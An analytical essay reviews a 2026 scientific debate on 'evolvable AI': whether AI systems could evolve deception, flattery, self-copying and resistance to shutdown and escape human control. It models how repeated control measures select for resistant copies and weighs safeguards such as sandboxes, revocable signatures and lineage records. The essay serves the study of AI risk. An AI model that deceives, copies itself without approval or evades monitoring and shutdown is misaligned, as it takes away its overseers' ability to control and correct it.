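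Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to let AI make more of their decisions, because those that don't will fall behind. He thinks they will adopt the most effective agents they can get, and he expects these to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules. Among animals, altruism evolves mainly towards relatives or partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either condition will hold between people and AI systems that are better than people at everything.

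In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept the three conditions but reject the conclusion. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because aggressive ones often did not get to reproduce. The conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

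They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Today's AI meets this test because engineers decide which models to build, copy and withdraw. Its development also differs from ordinary biological evolution in that engineers make large changes with some idea of the effect, and companies borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent.

This part of the answer is convincing, but Boudry and Friederich's claim that market competition need not favour dangerous systems is harder to judge. They cite aviation and nuclear energy, which became safer over the decades under competition and regulation. A plane crash is visible, investigators can usually find the cause, and the airline's own customers are among the victims, so unsafe airlines lose business. An AI system that harms people other than its buyers, or whose faults nobody can trace, would not face the same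 pressure. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI's wide range of uses and its opacity make it harder to regulate, but they reply that neither creates selection for selfishness in particular.

They also think domesticated AI systems can be dangerous. An army could breed them for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. And they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision, could evolve over many generations to resist being switched off.

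They note that a highly intelligent system might instead plan its own successors, in which case selection would still not be blind. This is a fair objection to an evolutionary forecast, but it is not very reassuring, because people would have lost control either way.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in PNAS about *evolvable AI*, by which they mean AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes the breeder setting from the ecosystem setting. They write that in the ecosystem setting, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra supports this for cheating and parasitism,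 and Ofria's organisms behaved in a way that misled an observer. It is harder to assess whether such outcomes are reliable, because researchers are more likely to write about systems in which something interesting evolved.

The three also think that the breeder setting becomes less safe as AI improves. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the reasoning. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits, such as milk yield in cows, that do not affect people's ability to control the organisms' reproduction. Developers, however, breed AI for cognitive ability, and people keep control through their advantage in that ability.

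They add that harm doesn't require high intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals. They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, because a system could pass on what it has learned and design its own improvements instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model could work out which function it needs to survive, then find and add code for it.

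In his own reply, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Maarten Boudry answers the point about cognitive ability with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for better play for decades, and they are now far stronger than any human but no harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

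The chess example shows that ability alone does not create a motive to escape. But the warning is also about the means to escape, and a chess program has almost none because it can only output moves. An agent that writes software and uses the internet can affect the systems meant to control it. If such an agent started to copy itself, by accident or on someone's instructions, greater ability would make it harder to stop, whatever the motive.

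In July 2026, PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism and a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and whether human control is as firm as Boudry says.

### Many breeders

Boudry's case seems to assume that a few companies control which models get copied. But anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry quotes a passage from the April paper in which Müller and colleagues write that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selects for obedience, platforms may later select for engagement or for getting past filters, and criminals may select for the ability to attack.

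Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only with more breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds without any central plan. Differing preferences should likewise pull AI in many directions, making it less likely that all of it becomes selfish. If criminals breed harmful systems, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions, not from blind selection.

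He is right that different preferences tend to cancel out, but preferences that the selectors share do not. Under Price's equation, selection changes a trait's average according to the trait's covariance with reproductive success across the whole population. Suppose half the users prefer formal answers and half prefer informal ones. The two covariances have opposite signs, so the average style stays about the same. Now suppose all users are 2 per cent more likely to keep and pass on versions that flatter them. That covariance has the same sign in both groups, so it does not cancel out. A flattering version that starts with 1 per cent of the copies has half of them after about 230 rounds, even if no user meant to breed for flattery.

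Breeders can also get the opposite of what they want even when they control every mating, as a farmer might by breeding from the best individual hens. Boudry and Friederich mention a similar case of breeders accidentally producing poisonous potatoes.

Selection by many people is therefore not blind, because the systems they copy still have to please someone. But people can choose each copy without anyone choosing the overall result. Boudry has the better argument on the fear that AI will evolve a drive to preserve itself, since people have little reason to prefer systems that resist being replaced. His argument is weaker against traits that help a system spread by pleasing its users.

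### Judging by outward behaviour

Müller and colleagues object that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their phenotypes, meaning what the systems do. Such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures, and the conflict between usefulness and controllability makes this worse. Boudry, who returned to the dispute after the July exchange, agrees about the tests but finds them less worrying. He points out in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, keeping the dogs they liked while knowing nothing about genes.

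The history of dogs is reassuring mainly because a dog can do only limited damage. A breeder who misjudges one animal puts a household at risk, and the next litter will be different. Developers, by contrast, make exact copies of a model and may run many at once, so every copy has any fault their tests missed. No finite number of tests can rule out a rare failure, and the acceptable failure rate is much lower when many copies share the same fault.

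The two sides also disagree about whether current systems deceive. Boudry writes that biologists define deception as false information that helps its sender survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading wing patterns fits this definition without intending anything, because moths with better patterns leave more offspring. A language model gains no such benefit from writing something deceptive. It learned from texts by people, who sometimes deceive, and produces similar text in similar situations. If anything, deceptive answers reduce a model's prospects, since companies train the behaviour away when they find it.

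Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from the training data. Both points can be true. The origin matters much less to someone who acts on a false answer, but it helps predict whether deception will improve over the generations, which happens only if successful deception leads to more copies.

Training the behaviour away also has a weakness, since companies can only act against deception they find, just as Ofria could only delete organisms that copied quickly during his test. Boudry and Friederich argue that the explanation is circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness. Ofria's organisms needed no selfish motive to evolve deceptive behaviour, but they already copied themselves, which Boudry and Friederich would call feral. The case therefore shows that deceptive behaviour can evolve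 under partial control, but not whether it can under full control.

### How close self-copying is

Müller and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that the ecosystem setting is near. In these experiments, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security faults in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but they are concerned that it could start evolution.

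For that to happen, the copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Computers copy files almost without error, so a model that only duplicates its weights produces identical systems, with no differences for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses also reproduce with hardly any variation. But an agent's prompts, notes and tools are easier to change. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, cite a system called Continual Harness in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. A copy that received those files along with the weights would inherit the changes.

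Outside the laboratory, new copies would also have to appear faster than existing ones disappear, so b would have to exceed d. A model with 100 billion weights at one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes and needs expensive processors, which somebody pays for and may check. One successful copy in a test is little evidence that b would exceed d under these conditions. Smaller models and cheaper hardware would make that more likely.

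Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents edit their own code, as a step towards the ecosystem setting. Boudry correctly answers that people chose its tests and that none of its agents reproduced on their own. But the machine does show that a language model can supply useful heritable variation, so an escaped system would not have to depend on random errors.

The April paper asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry considers this exaggerated because the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say that he misread them, and that they meant the routes by which such diseases reach people were known before the pandemic and could have been limited by stricter regulation. They concede most of his point about timing, since they write that evolvable AI may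 only be in its earliest stages.

### Control that selects for resistance

If an evolving system did escape, attempts to remove it would also select for the copies that are hardest to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones with less competition.

Suppose that each round of control removes a fraction k of the susceptible copies and none of the resistant ones. After t rounds:

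resistant/susceptible = starting ratio/(1 − k)^t

If one copy in a million is resistant and k is 99 per cent, the ratio starts at 10^−6 and rises a hundredfold per round, so it reaches 1 after three rounds. More thorough control makes this happen sooner. With k at 99.9 per cent, it takes two rounds.

The formula does not depend on how fast the copies multiply between rounds, as long as both kinds multiply equally. But that speed determines whether the population recovers. If the survivors multiply tenfold after each round, a population of 100 million develops like this:

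| Round | Susceptible | Resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 6 | 100 | 100,000,000 |

After three rounds the total has fallen by 99.8 per cent, so anyone tracking only the total would think the control was working. After six rounds the population is back at its original size, and the control hardly affects it.

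The outcome depends heavily on the size of the population when control begins. Among 1,000 copies, the chance that even one is resistant is about 0.1 per cent, so the same measure would very probably wipe them out before resistance appeared. Combining measures also helps. If one copy in a million can resist the first measure, one in a million can resist the second, and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, only one in a trillion can resist both. The chance that 100 million copies include one of these is about one in 10,000. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason.

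Both defences are weaker against a system that can design its own variants, because resistance then doesn't have to be present at the start. The two kinds of resistance also may not be independent, because a system that can recognise when someone is monitoring it might use that one ability to evade several measures.

Boudry accepts that people could probably never eradicate AI systems evolving in the wild. He expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, as with computer viruses, which he calls the closest existing comparison. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have kept up for decades by updating their tools, and no virus has caused a true catastrophe. The calculation above leaves out such updates because it assumes that defenders use the same measure in every round.

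The record is evidence that defenders can adapt, but most computer viruses do not evolve. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that these viruses copy themselves without variation, so the improvements come from the people who write them. Defenders have therefore mostly competed with human programmers, who work at about the same speed as they do. They have little experience with programs that produce and test their own improvements. But defenders would also have AI to help them, and Boudry expects domesticated systems to hunt down the feral ones.

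Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is reassuring only if escaped AI would depend on people as a parasite depends on its host. The press release from Szathmáry's institute describes a competitor, a copying system that uses up resources people need. Competitors sometimes eliminate each other, and Boudry mentions the large mammals that early humans drove to extinction. He considers that a special case because the humans were clever and the other mammals were not, whereas feral AI would face other AI.

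### Proposed safeguards

Selection favors AI systems that escape imperfect control, so Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete". They also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. According to *Evolving AI* (2026), they further propose running evolving systems only in isolated sandboxes and releasing the results after thorough testing. This may not be enough, according to the same article, because a system prone to deception might pass the tests and behave differently after release.

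Complete control is probably unachievable, because people have already downloaded many models with public weights and no authority can recall those copies. Incomplete control is still worth having, since the resistance argument applies only once a population copies itself and varies. Making such a population harder to start reduces the risk without selecting for anything. So does keeping the population small, if control begins before a resistant copy exists.

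In their reply, Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out what is lost by doing without a technology. He blames it for the opposition to nuclear power, which he says led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. His objection would be strong against a general halt on AI, but it has little force against a ban on releasing self-copying agents, which he himself supports. Such a ban would sacrifice little because few useful products need to copy themselves without permission.

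A ban requires a way to recognise the systems it covers. Rana and Singh, who work at the Indian Council of Medical Research, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but too vague to enforce. They propose that developers assess five properties:

| Property | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Copying | The system can create new instances of itself |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools, code or added weights persist |
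| Variation | The system can rewrite, retrain, merge or extend its parts |
| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, survival or evasion favour some variants |
| Access | It can use browsers, command lines, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures |

The first four are the conditions for evolution in a form an inspector could check, and the fifth indicates how far the system could spread. For high-impact agents, Rana and Singh would also require records of descent showing where each prompt, memory, set of added weights and merged model came from. They would allow release only under fixed limits. An agent could not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would run in a sandbox and carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. Independent logs would record risky actions, and the developer would have to pass shutdown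 tests in unfamiliar conditions.

These limits are easier to audit than a general demand for control, but most of them are prohibitions, and Rana and Singh do not say how much of each property is too much. A commercial assistant that remembers its users, writes its own tools and competes for customers already has inheritance, variation, selection and access. The limit on copying therefore matters most, because people keep a veto over the other four properties as long as they approve every new instance.

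One possible measure, which follows from the growth formula, is the average number of copies a copy makes over its lifetime. If it makes b new copies per round and disappears with probability d each round, that average is b/d. If the average stays below 1 for every variant when nobody approves the copying, each line eventually dies out. Testers could estimate it in a sandbox, but the result would apply only to the conditions they tried. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, deriving three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

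Signatures and records of descent work only if developers use them. Boudry thinks that AI will probably go feral at some point, through accidental or deliberate release. Good records could help investigators trace an accident to its source, but someone who wants to release a self-copying system can take a public model and remove its signature before releasing it.
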